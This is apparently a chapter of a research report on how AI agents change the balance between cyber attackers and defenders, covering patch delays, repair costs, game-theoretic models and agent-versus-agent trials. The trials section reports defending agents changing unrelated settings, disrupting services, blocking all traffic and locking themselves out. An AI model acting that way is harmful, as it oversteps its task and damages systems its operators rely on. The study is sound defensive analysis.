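Organizations were slow to install patches even before AI agents sped up exploitation. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit, while mass exploitation typically appeared within five days. The 2025 edition found that organizations fully fixed only 54% of the exploited flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as VPN gateways, and took a median of 32 days.

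AI has since shortened the time attackers need to produce an exploit. Xiao and colleagues' agents turned Windows patches into exploits within hours. The table shows how many days a machine is exposed to attack if the first exploit appears one day after the patch instead of five.

| Patch installed on | Exploit on day 5 | Exploit on day 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 2 days | 6 days | 200% |
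| Day 14 | 9 days | 13 days | 44% |
| Day 55 | 50 days | 54 days | 8% |

When attackers develop exploits faster, organizations that patch within a week lose most of the advantage of patching quickly. An organization that takes two months to patch is exposed for about as long as before, although more attackers could target it if exploits cost less to develop. It can cut its exposure in half by installing patches twice as fast, which requires almost no AI.

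Faster exploit development also weakens the usual rules for publishing vulnerabilities. Anthropic follows the industry's convention of withholding details for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to update. But an attacker who can work backward from the patch doesn't need the details. At the pace Verizon measured in 2024, more than half of the affected systems would still lack the patch after 45 days. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw, so open-source projects need to patch and release faster.

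In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) wrote in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was describing a marked rise in AI-driven attacks. Neither source gives figures, so we can't tell from them whether the patches helped attackers.

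### Why organizations patch slowly

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, begins his explanation in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones. An attacker wants to know whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection. Defenders more often need a budget to replace an old server, a time to take a system offline for patching, or approval for a firewall change that might break something. Heaton's *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (2026) highlights Chismon's remark that defense is "a cost of doing business", one priority among many, while attacking is the attacker's whole job.

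Chismon's argument has three other parts, which Martin describes in more detail. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware makes contact. A defender's agent often doesn't, since a quiet network may be secure or may have an intruder nobody has noticed. Attackers also usually lose little when they fail, while a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the service it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each change and answer for it. Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

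Some of this caution is worth its cost. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing a $200,000 outage, and a week of testing reduces the chance to 0.1%. Testing then saves $1,800 on average. If a break-in would cost $1 million, the week's delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.18%. If the chance is 0.5%, the delay costs $5,000 on average, and it is better to install the patch at once. But if AI can run the same tests in a day, the delay costs only about $700, and testing is worthwhile again.

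The argument is strongest for organizations that run old, interconnected systems, such as hospitals and factories. It applies less to software developers. A maintainer's agent can rerun the exploit against the patched program and run the project's tests, which shows reasonably clearly whether the patch works, on a machine that nobody depends on. Some of the political delays are also quick to remove. Heaton notes that a director can approve time for patching, or the replacement of an obsolete system, in an afternoon.

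The NCSC suggests that defenders start by using agents for low-risk work, such as summarizing threat reports, and judge each proposed use by its reach, its impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the agent is and whether people can undo its actions. An agent that drafts a firewall rule for approval easily meets these criteria, but one that changes rules across a hospital network by itself probably doesn't. Chismon doesn't advise defenders to avoid agents, but regards making such autonomous action safe enough as an unsolved problem. The NCSC is nevertheless building Cyber Shield, a national defense system meant to find and fix weaknesses with agents.

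### How much AI speeds repair

AISI's search of its own research platform shows what a capable organization can do now. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how engineers and security staff spent two weeks and under £1,000 in tokens looking for configuration mistakes in a separate copy of the platform. The models found several serious problems, including a mistake that let one user impersonate others, and AISI fixed them. Its engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find the five-step attack path that used this mistake.

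AISI compared three methods. Asking a coding agent to review the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports rated high or critical. But many were less serious than the model had rated them, or described deliberate design choices. Only the most experienced engineers could sort them, so this method took the most human time. Running an agent inside the test environment, or having a security researcher direct it, took more preparation but gave more conclusive results. Both methods found the impersonation flaw.

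The token bill was probably a small part of the cost. If five people had worked full time for the two weeks at £400 a day each, their time would have cost £20,000, at least 20 times as much as the tokens. AISI could quickly fix what it found because it owned the system and the people searching for flaws worked alongside the people who ran it. A company that rents its software from several suppliers would have to persuade each of them to make the fixes. The study is good evidence that AI can help repair a system, but without a comparison group it can't show how much faster AI made the work.

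AI tools now help write patches too, and systems in a US government contest have written them without human help. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a product that drafts a patch for each validated finding. A person must still approve the patch before deployment, as SecurityWeek also reports. In the Firefox example, cutting the time to prepare a patch from eight hours to one would save $23,100, or 27% of the total. That is more than twice what would be saved by cutting the price of candidates to a tenth.

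Review could use up some of that saving. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a person can review one fix that changes how a program behaves, but a hundred such fixes are hard to understand together. If reviewing and releasing an AI-written patch took ten hours instead of six, more than half of the $23,100 saving would be lost. They recommend that every patch come with an explanation of what the code used to assume, why that was unsafe, what changed and what might break. Mozilla valued the small test cases and draft patches in Anthropic's reports for the same reason.

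### Patching, rebuilding and isolating

Patching individual flaws is the right response to a known danger, but it leaves undiscovered flaws in place. A defender can also rebuild software so that a whole class of flaws can't occur, or reduce what an attacker gains from any flaw by isolating or retiring the system.

Memory errors are the most important class of flaw to remove. They let an attacker read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory that a program should not touch. About two-thirds of the roughly 90 CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard in November describe such errors. Their share of all flaws may be lower, because a memory error often crashes the program, which makes it easy for an agent to confirm.

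Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these errors. Google began writing much of the new code for its Android operating system in memory-safe languages around 2019, while leaving most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to less than 20% in 2025. Google estimated in 2025 that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory errors per line as its older C and C++ code. Rust changes also spent 25% less time in review, and Google had to undo them a quarter as often. Different teams wrote different kinds of code, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but that can't explain most of a thousandfold difference in memory errors.

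Google could leave old code alone partly because older code usually has fewer flaws. It estimated that five-year-old code has between a third and a seventh as many vulnerabilities per line as new code. AI search weakens this argument somewhat, because agents have found exploitable flaws that survived for more than 20 years. A new language also doesn't prevent logic errors. Anthropic's published findings include a login bypass in the chat program Rocket.Chat and a way to forge certificates in the wolfSSL encryption library, and Rust alone would not have prevented either.

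Formal verification can rule out more kinds of error by mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose proof Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009. The proof covered 8,700 lines of code and took about 11 person-years, not counting nine more for general tools. At the same rate, ten million lines would take more than 12,000 person-years. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the specification describes the right behavior.

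AI should make verification much less laborious, because a program can check each proof automatically. This gives an agent writing a proof the clear success signal that Chismon says defenders often lack. But people still have to write the specification, and most companies could not state exactly what their billing system should never do. For now, verification suits small components that much else depends on, such as encryption code or the barrier between two systems.

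Isolation limits the damage from flaws that remain. Chrome and Firefox run different websites in separate processes. Charles Reis and colleagues at Google found in 2019 that doing this in Chrome used 9% to 13% more memory and slowed page loading by less than 2.25%. In a test of an unmanned helicopter for DARPA, the US military's research agency, attackers began with access to one part of the onboard computer. In six weeks, they could not break out of it to disrupt the flight. The attackers were human and the test took place years before AI agents existed, so it would be worth repeating with AI agents.

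Retiring a system removes its known and unknown flaws together. A simple calculation shows when a larger, one-time measure of this kind costs less than patching:

break-even number of flaws = one-time cost / cost per repair

At $3,900 per repair, isolating a system for $40,000 pays for itself if it avoids about ten repairs, and replacing it for $500,000 pays for itself if it avoids about 128. Many old systems never need that many repairs, but this calculation leaves out the losses from flaws that attackers find first. Cheap AI search also finds more flaws, which makes these one-time measures more attractive, while cheap AI patching makes them less attractive. The NCSC thinks organizations have spent too little on such measures. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned in November that "tech on the cheap" had left British organizations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses.

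### Slowing the attacker down

Defenders can also gain time by slowing attacks. In a 2025 analysis for CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, Lohn argues that AI could help defenders more than attackers because defenders control the systems and can impose delays and friction. A bank, for example, can delay the first transfer to a new payee by a day, and a company can limit how many files an account can copy in an hour.

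An attacker can't shorten such a wait by buying more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network took a median of 15.4 hours. Suppose a security team needs 24 hours to notice an intruder and shut it out. Five four-hour waits in a row would extend the median attack to about 35 hours, giving the team time to stop it. An attacker who can start several waits at once loses less time, so delays work best between steps that depend on each other.

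Lohn regards the defenders' advantage as far from guaranteed. It depends on AI reliably doing the work that now overwhelms defenders, and on defenders keeping up with newly discovered vulnerabilities. The Glasswing counts suggest that open-source maintainers aren't yet keeping up. Adding AI to a network can also create new weaknesses, since AI components are often vulnerable themselves, may concentrate too much information or control in one place, and can leave people without manual controls during an attack.

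Friction also slows legitimate users. If 1,000 employees each lose five minutes a day and an hour of their time is worth $50, the company loses about $1 million a year. A wait before a new administrator account becomes active costs much less because few employees ever need one, and it still slows the many attackers who do. A similar wait on every change to the network can delay repairs. A company that adds delays therefore needs a fast route for urgent patches, with somebody available to approve them at any hour.

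## Calculating the balance from search and repair together

A defender who finds vulnerabilities quickly but repairs them slowly can be as exposed as one who does the reverse. Two papers from October 2026 combine search and repair in one calculation. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) calculates when attacking stops being worthwhile. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often attackers exploit a vulnerability before a patch removes it.

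### A discovery race with a repair at the end

Majumdar and Chavan write about protecting AI systems, but their race could describe any vulnerability that both sides are looking for. It uses six quantities:

- a, the search effort the attacker pays for
- r, the attacker's discovery rate per unit of effort
- m, the defender's discovery rate
- w, the repair rate, meaning how fast the defender ends a compromise
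- v, the attacker's gain per unit of time while access lasts
- c, the attacker's cost per unit of effort

A rate is one divided by an average wait, so a defender with m = 0.1 per day takes ten days on average to find the vulnerability. The attacker finds it at the rate r × a. If the defender gets there first, the opportunity is gone. Otherwise the attacker has access until the defender ends it. The chance of compromise is

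r × a / (r × a + m)

This is the contest function from the 50-system example, with discovery rates in place of spending. If both sides run the same model on the same code for the same number of tokens, their discovery rates should be about equal, so the chance is about one half.

A compromise lasts 1 / w on average, so the attacker's expected profit is

(v / w) × r × a / (r × a + m) − c × a

The first small unit of effort raises the chance of compromise by about r / m. It is therefore worth v × r / (m × w) to the attacker, and it costs c. Each further unit adds less than the one before, so if the first unit doesn't pay, no amount of effort does. Attack stops paying when

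m × w ≥ v × r / c

The defender can reach this threshold by searching faster, repairing faster or both. If the product falls short, an attacker who chooses the most profitable effort succeeds with probability

1 − √(m × w × c / (v × r))

In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, v is 4 and the other five quantities start at 1, so m × w starts at 1 and has to reach 4.

| m | w | Attacker's best effort | Chance of compromise | Expected time compromised |
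|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the first row, the attacker's most profitable choice happens to be parity. Doubling either of the defender's rates lowers the chance of compromise by the same amount, but doubling the repair rate also halves how long a compromise lasts.

The condition depends on how the attacker profits. An attacker who copies a whole database in the first hour gains a lump sum V, and ending the access a week later does not reduce that gain. The repair rate then no longer matters, and the defender needs m ≥ V × r / c from discovery alone. However, real attackers also pay fixed costs, which the model leaves out. In the first row of the table, the attacker's expected profit is 1, so a fixed cost above 1 would prevent the attack without any further defense.

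### Cheaper search for both sides

Let x be what the defender pays to raise m by one unit, y what it pays to raise w by one unit, and m₀ and w₀ the rates it already has. If both rates need to rise, the least it must spend to make attack unprofitable is

2 × √(x × y × v × r / c) − x × m₀ − y × w₀

The first term is the full cost of achieving both rates, and the other terms subtract the capability already in place. The first term grows with the square root of v × r / c because the two rates are multiplied together and the defender can divide the work between them.

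Now suppose AI halves the cost of search for both sides. The defender's x falls by half, but so does the attacker's c, so x / c stays the same and the first term doesn't change. With x and y at 1 in the earlier example:

| Change in prices | First term | Extra spending to deter attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Search costs half as much for both sides | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| The defender's repair costs half as much too | 2.8 | 1.8 |

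Extra spending rises in the second row because the defender's existing discovery capability now costs less to match. If the defender's existing search budget also buys twice as much discovery, extra spending stays at 2.0. Either way, cheaper search for both sides does not save the defender money. The first term falls only when repair gets cheaper as well, and halving the price of repair cuts that term by 29%.

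Making attack unprofitable isn't always the best use of a defender's money. Majumdar and Chavan give a case in which x is 1.5, y is 2 and a compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time. Stopping attack altogether would cost 3.4. The defender does better to spend 1.4 and accept a one-in-three chance of compromise, with an expected loss of 1.6. In another example, they cut the attacker's costs to an eighth, and the defender's best response was to put all its new money into repair. Its spending and losses totaled 4.1, compared with 6.6 for a defender who could improve only discovery.

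### Which discoveries count

The value of m is easy to overestimate. The formula covers a single vulnerability, but if a program has 100 that would serve the attacker equally well, the defender still has to find the one the attacker uses, as in Anderson's example. The attacker's r is then 100 times as high, so m × w must also be 100 times as high to make attack unprofitable.

The race also ends only when the defender has neutralized the flaw, so reporting it to a maintainer isn't enough. In a related result, Majumdar and Chavan multiply the chance of discovery by the chance that the repair works. If maintainers fix one in eight of the flaws reported to them, m is about an eighth of the value calculated from search alone.

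Project Glasswing provides rare data on what happens when defenders search faster. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large US firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that could not get it. The firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

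That fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because disclosing more flaws lowers the share even if attackers exploit just as many as before. Mosk found no change in the number of vulnerabilities exploited, whereas doubling m in the example with v = 4 would have cut compromises by about 40%. Most of the extra flaws found may have been ones attackers would not have used, or attackers may have been getting better tools during the same months. A doubling of a defender's disclosures therefore does not show that m has doubled.

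### A queue of patches and a growing number of attackers

Majumdar and Chavan's race has one attacker and one vulnerability at a time. Cosandal and colleagues model a steady supply of vulnerabilities that compete for the same patching team, and each vulnerability attracts more attackers the longer it stays open.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| γ | New vulnerabilities per unit of time | 0.8 |
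| δ | Rate at which the defender discovers each vulnerability | 0.25 |
| μ | Patches the defender can complete per unit of time | 1 |
| λ₀ | Attackers who find a vulnerability independently, per unit of time | 0.4 |
| λ | Further attackers that each active attacker attracts, per unit of time | 0.4 |
| θ | Rate at which an active attacker exploits the vulnerability and then leaves | 0.25 |

With the baseline values, the defender takes 1 / δ = 4 units of time on average to discover a vulnerability. The vulnerability then joins a queue, which the team patches in order of discovery. A patch takes one unit of work, but the team is busy 80% of the time, so most vulnerabilities have to wait. For this type of queue, waiting and patching together take 1 / (μ − γ) = 5 units on average. A vulnerability therefore lasts 9 units on average.

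Meanwhile the number of attackers grows at the net rate κ = λ − θ = 0.15, because each one attracts others faster than it leaves. Let s stand for μ − γ, which is 0.2, and let g be the average factor by which attackers multiply during a vulnerability's life:

g = δ × s / ((δ − κ) × (s − κ)) = 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 10

The expected number of exploits per vulnerability is then

(θ × λ₀ / κ) × ((g − 1) / κ − 1 / s − 1 / δ) = 0.667 × (60 − 5 − 4) = 34

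A vulnerability that lasted exactly 9 units would have fewer than 7 exploits. The average is 34 because a few vulnerabilities stay open much longer, and attackers have multiplied many times by then.

The formula works only if δ and s are both larger than κ. If δ is smaller than κ, the number of attackers on a vulnerability grows faster than the chance that it is still undiscovered shrinks. Longer lifetimes then contribute more and more to the average, which has no upper limit even though any single vulnerability has a finite number of exploits.

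### What happens when both sides' AI doubles

Cosandal and colleagues represent better AI with two multipliers. The attackers' multiplier raises λ and λ₀, and the defender's raises δ and μ. Both are 1 in the baseline. When both are 2:

- attackers grow at 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55
- the defender discovers vulnerabilities at 0.5
- the patching queue clears at 2 − 0.8 = 1.2

Patching is now more than fast enough, but attackers grow faster than discovery does, so the expected number of exploits is unbounded. Equal gains have made an already bad situation much worse.

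The expected number of exploits stays finite only if the defender's multiplier, d, meets two conditions. Discovery requires 0.25 × d > 0.55, so d must exceed 2.2. Patching requires d − 0.8 > 0.55, so d must exceed 1.35. The defender therefore needs more than a 2.2-fold gain to offset the attackers' twofold gain. When d is 2.21, the expected number is 238. At 2.27 that number is back to about 33, and at 3 it is 2. If the attackers' multiplier were 10, the same calculation would require the defender's to exceed 15.

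### Testing the result

Doubling every rate in the model makes events happen twice as fast but leaves the expected number of exploits per vulnerability at 34. The unbounded result therefore depends on holding fixed the arrival rate of new vulnerabilities, γ, and the exploit rate, θ, as Cosandal and colleagues do.

| What doubles | Attacker growth | Discovery | Queue clearance | Exploits per vulnerability |
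|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| All six rates | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |
| All except γ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| All except θ | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Unbounded |
| All except γ and θ | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |

The defender does worse because θ is held fixed, while holding γ fixed helps. In this model attackers leave once they have exploited the vulnerability, so they accumulate if AI attracts more of them without speeding up their work. That is hard to justify, because AI speeds up exploitation too. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the average time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, which means that attacks typically begin a week before the patch. But it is also doubtful that attackers leave after one exploit, because a criminal group with a working exploit will usually try it on other victims. If attackers never left, their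 number would grow at a rate of 0.4 even in the baseline, and the expected number would be unbounded without any AI.

Speeding everything up equally still hurts the defender. With all six rates doubled, each vulnerability has 34 exploits as before, but vulnerabilities arrive twice as often, so exploits per unit of time rise from 27 to 54. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in an earlier model, in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. Speeding up everything fourfold left the size of the backlog unchanged and raised exploits from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Their absolute figures look too low, since patches and exploits together don't account for all the vulnerabilities that arrive, but the fourfold rise follows from the scaling alone. A company that measures its security by break-ins per year would see it get worse, even though neither side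 has gained on the other.

The 2.2-fold requirement also assumes that AI improves discovery and patching by the same factor. After the equal doubling, the defender has a discovery rate of 0.5 and a patching rate of 2, for a total of 2.5. If it could shift 0.35 from patching to discovery, both discovery and queue clearance would run at 0.85, and the expected number of exploits would be 3.8. Cosandal and colleagues prove that this equal split is the best use of a fixed total, provided that a unit of either rate takes the same resources. The defender in their example is therefore limited more by how it divides AI between the two stages than by how much AI it has.

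The change would be smaller in practice than "unbounded" suggests, because no system runs forever. If the owner retires every system 20 units of time after a vulnerability appears in it, the expected number of exploits rises by about half, from 13 in the baseline to 20 after the equal doubling.

So equal gains can hurt the defender, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on which steps AI speeds up. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, the defender has to get from a flaw to an installed patch, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. AI speeds up most of the work but not installation. Giving both sides the same AI model at once doesn't help the defender and can hurt, while giving it to the defender first does help. The assumed gains from AI come from a panel of language models acting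 as experts, so they are only informed guesses.

### If attackers lose interest

The number of potential attackers is limited, so they can't multiply forever. Cosandal and colleagues therefore also study a milder model in which each attacker attracts fewer others over time. The rate starts at λ when the first attacker finds the vulnerability and falls to λ × e^(−βt) after time t, where β is how fast interest fades. The number of attackers rises at first and then declines, so the expected number of exploits is always finite. In this model, only one attacker finds the vulnerability independently, and that change alone would reduce the baseline from 34 exploits to about 10.

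With the earlier baseline values, this model reverses the result when interest fades moderately fast. If β is 0.1, so that interest halves about every 7 units of time, the expected number of exploits is 1.9, and doubling both sides' AI lowers it to 1.4. If interest takes 35 units to halve, doubling leaves the number at 3.8. Equal doubling hurts the defender only if interest takes longer than 35 units to halve, which is very slow compared with the 9 units that a vulnerability lasts on average.

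How fast interest fades probably varies a great deal between vulnerabilities. GreyNoise's *2026 State of the Edge Report* (2026) counted 7.3 million sessions aimed at vulnerabilities from before 2015, four times as many as for those from 2023 and 2024. But one vulnerability from 1999 accounted for most of the 7.3 million, and many of the sessions could be automated probes that no longer succeed anywhere. The count shows that attackers keep trying some old flaws for decades, but it is weak evidence about the typical flaw.

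### The missing measurements

Neither model is based on data from real incidents. Majumdar and Chavan call their values illustrative, and Cosandal and colleagues checked their formulas only against simulations of their own model. The 34 exploits and the 2.2-fold requirement are therefore examples of how the calculation works, not estimates of any company's risk.

The patching side is the easiest to measure. In *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) estimated how many people at a logistics company were handling security tickets and how many tickets they resolved per day, using only the times at which the company opened and resolved each ticket. For the longest period they estimated 107 people and 13.9 tickets a day, and the company's records showed about 103 and 15.4. During a 24-week transition, though, they estimated 32.9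 tickets a day when the true figure was 23.6. The method seems reliable in steady conditions but could mislead a company in the middle of a surge. The data also contain no exploits, so they can't be used to study attackers.

Real repair times don't fit the models' assumptions either. Both October models use exponential waiting times, in which very long delays are extremely rare. Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and found that long delays were far more common. If delays have such a long tail, the version with unlimited attacker growth gives an unbounded expected number of exploits whenever attackers multiply at all, whatever the defensive multiplier. A defender would therefore learn more from the slowest tenth of its repairs than from its average repair time.

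Public records can't fill the gap yet. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) covers 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Only 15.7% had a dated patch, and none had a date for when the flaw was reported to the vendor. Most of the exploitation dates were when a catalog listed the vulnerability, which could be years after the first attack. In an early version of the data, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually when someone published exploit code.

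Bonhomme and Dulaunoy ask publishers to release the dates when a vendor received a report, acknowledged it and made a fix available, and when someone first observed exploitation. Those dates would help estimate discovery, patching and exploit rates across the industry. Installation dates would still be missing, because only the organizations that run the software have them. Estimating λ and β would also require weekly counts of the separate attackers who try each vulnerability after the first attacker does.

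### A procedure for one organization

A defender can still make a rough estimate for a single system, or for a group of similar ones, from the following inputs.

| Input | Where to get it |
|---|---|
| Discovery rate, m or δ | Average time from the creation of a flaw to its discovery, for flaws that outsiders also found |
| Patching queue, μ − γ | Average time from discovery to an installed patch, from ticket records |
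| Repair rate, w | Average time from break-in to removal of the intruder, from incident records and exercises |
| Attacker's search rate and cost, r and c | Trials on a copy of the system with a model that attackers can get, including the cost of labor |
| Attacker's gain, v | Ransom demands or the resale price of access, divided by the days that access lasts |
| Attackers' growth and loss of interest, λ and β | Logs or decoy systems that record who tries a known flaw and when |

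The calculation then has five steps.

1. Choose the attacker and the unit of time. A criminal group and a state need separate estimates, because v and r differ so much between them.
2. Multiply m by w and compare the result with v × r / c. If the attacker profits mainly in the first hours, compare m alone with V × r / c.
3. If the product is too small, calculate the chance of compromise and the expected time compromised. See which of the two rates lowers the losses more per dollar.
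4. Compare the time a flaw waits for discovery with the time it waits for an installed patch. Put new resources into the longer wait first, unless the shorter one is much cheaper to reduce.
5. Repeat the calculation with the attacker's search at half the cost and the defender's repair rate unchanged. Then repeat it with several values for whichever input is least certain.

Suppose a company takes 50 days on average to find a usable flaw and 10 days to remove an intruder, so m is 0.02 per day and w is 0.1. Access is worth $5,000 a day to a criminal group, and each $1,000 the group spends on searching adds 0.01 per day to its discovery rate. Then m × w is 0.002, but v × r / c is 5,000 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.05, so the company falls short by a factor of 25. The group does best by spending $8,000, which gives it an 80% chance of success, and the company can expect 8 days of compromise per flaw.

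If the company removed intruders in 5 days instead of 10, the group's chance of success would fall only to 72%, but the expected time would fall to 3.6 days. If the company instead cut the time it takes to find flaws from 50 days to 25, the chance would also fall to 72%, but the expected time would be 7.2 days. Halving the cost of the group's search would raise its chance of success against the original defenses from 80% to 86%. To make the attack unprofitable at the original prices, the company would have to do both tasks five times as fast, finding flaws in 10 days and removing intruders in 2.

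## Checking the estimate against trials and real attacks

The company in the last example had to know how fast a criminal group finds flaws for every $1,000 it spends, and most companies could only guess. Trials in which AI agents attack and defend the same system can show whether such guesses are reasonable. A fair trial would give both sides equal compute, let them act at the same time, and count it as a failure if the defender shuts down the service it is protecting. Each of the main trials since 2025 lacks at least one of these conditions.

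### Fifteen-minute contests

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on a commercial hacking platform. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent defending its own computer and another attacking the opponent's, for a total of 46 attacks and 46 defenses across the matches. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

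| Result | Cases out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw significantly more often than attackers got in (p = 0.02), but they lost this lead when they also had to keep services running. Attackers did better by 4 and 13 percentage points on the two stricter measures, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance in a sample of 46. The trial found no clear advantage for either side, but it did not show that the two are equal.

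It is unclear whether patching kept attackers out. According to the match records, attackers got into eight of the 25 computers whose defenders had patched something (32%) and five of the other 21 (24%). That difference could be chance, but if patching were effective, attackers should have got into the patched computers less often. One likely reason they didn't is that both agents used the same model, so computers whose flaws were easy for the defender to find were also easy to attack. Some defenders may also have patched too late, or patched a different flaw from the one the attacker used.

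Patching also made service disruptions more common. Only 44% of the patched computers kept all their services running throughout, compared with 67% of the others. Balassone and colleagues report that defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, and that people sometimes had to redirect the agents.

The two sides had the same model and the same time limit, but nobody controlled their spending. One team spent $112 over all the matches and the other spent $82, with no breakdown between attack and defense. Defenders also had the administrator's password, while attackers started with only a network address. A team's two agents together read only about 285,000 tokens per match, around 1% of the fewest any model has needed to complete AISI's "The Last Ones". The results may therefore be weak evidence about an attacker who can afford a long run. The lead author's company, Alias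 Robotics, makes the agent software used in the trial, and the paper urges defenders to adopt it.

### Defenders on larger networks

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, ran an attacking agent with and without an AI defender on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack and defense. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all the defended runs. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that a company can run on its own machines.

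The table shows what the attacker took. The first four rows count flags, which are hidden files that stand for valuable data, and the last two count computers.

| Network and defense | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers, one guarded | 6 of 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 computers, all guarded | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 computers, one guarded | 20 of 30 | 18–21 | 18–20 |
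| 30 computers, all guarded | 20 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Enterprise network | 11 of 13 | 6 | 11 |
| Military network | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's headline result is that defenders cut attackers' success from 41–100% to 0–55%. The 55% comes from the enterprise network, where the attacker took six computers instead of 11. The headline range leaves out several worse results. When the defender guarded only one of 30 computers, the attacker took at least 60% of the flags, and alias2-mini saved no computers on the enterprise network.

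The best results came on the 30-computer network, where the defenders stopped the attacker by blocking traffic so broadly that nobody could reach any of the servers. This counted as complete success because the trial measured only what the attacker captured, but it would have been a failure under the rules of the 15-minute contests.

The smaller model's results show how much a defender's success can depend on the network. On the military network, alias2-mini put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, but strong passwords and other existing protections kept the attacker out. On the enterprise network, it noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours. Early detection helped very little, though, because alias2-mini didn't change any of the network's passwords, and it locked itself out after four hours. Opus did change passwords, which increased the time the attacker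 needed from four hours to about 12.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give the defenders' costs on the 6-computer and 30-computer networks but not the attackers', so the trial can't show what happens when both sides spend the same amount. Defenders' costs can differ greatly for the same result. On the 30-computer network, 30 copies of Opus, each guarding one computer, cost $63, while a single copy controlling the whole network cost $1.31, and both setups held the attacker to zero. On the enterprise and military networks, the defender had a 30-minute head start and the administrators' passwords, and each combination of network and defending model ran only once. Alias Robotics also makes alias2-mini, and a partner in the study, CYBER RANGES, sells simulated networks.

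*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives a better idea of how much the results vary. It ran the enterprise and military networks ten times each, with the attacker imitating five known hacking groups. The attacker won all ten runs on the enterprise network. On the military network, the defender won nine and drew one, although in one of the nine the attacker took two computers after the defender's session had ended.

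A better defending model limited the damage on the enterprise network but did not prevent it. Opus lost an average of 4.6 computers per run (range 2 to 8), while alias2-mini lost an average of 9.8 (range 6 to 12). The fastest complete takeover took 84 minutes, and Opus did not detect it.

Ten of the 20 runs had Opus on both sides, so the two sides were equal in model quality, though not necessarily in tokens. The defender won five of the ten, which happens to match what the simple contest function A / (A + D) predicts for equal spending. But the defender lost all five runs on one network and won all five on the other, so a 50% estimate would have been badly wrong for either network.

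Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout decided the outcome, because the military network was divided into isolated segments and the enterprise network was not. But a comparison of only two networks can't separate the effect of layout from the effects of their other differences. The enterprise network also had factory-set and reused passwords, which may have mattered just as much. Both weaknesses existed before the attack began, and a defender could replace the passwords with very little compute.

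### Equal budgets on separate tests

*Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) comes closest to matching budgets in dollars, though it tested attackers and defenders separately. It gave most models up to $2.10 for each of 39 hacking challenges and each of 31 questions about two recorded intrusions. It then recalculated the scores as if every attempt had stopped at $0.80. The table shows how many percentage points the budget beyond $0.80 added to the scores.

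| Model | Attack score at $0.80 | Gain | Defense score at $0.80 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 2.6 | 74.1% | 6.9 |
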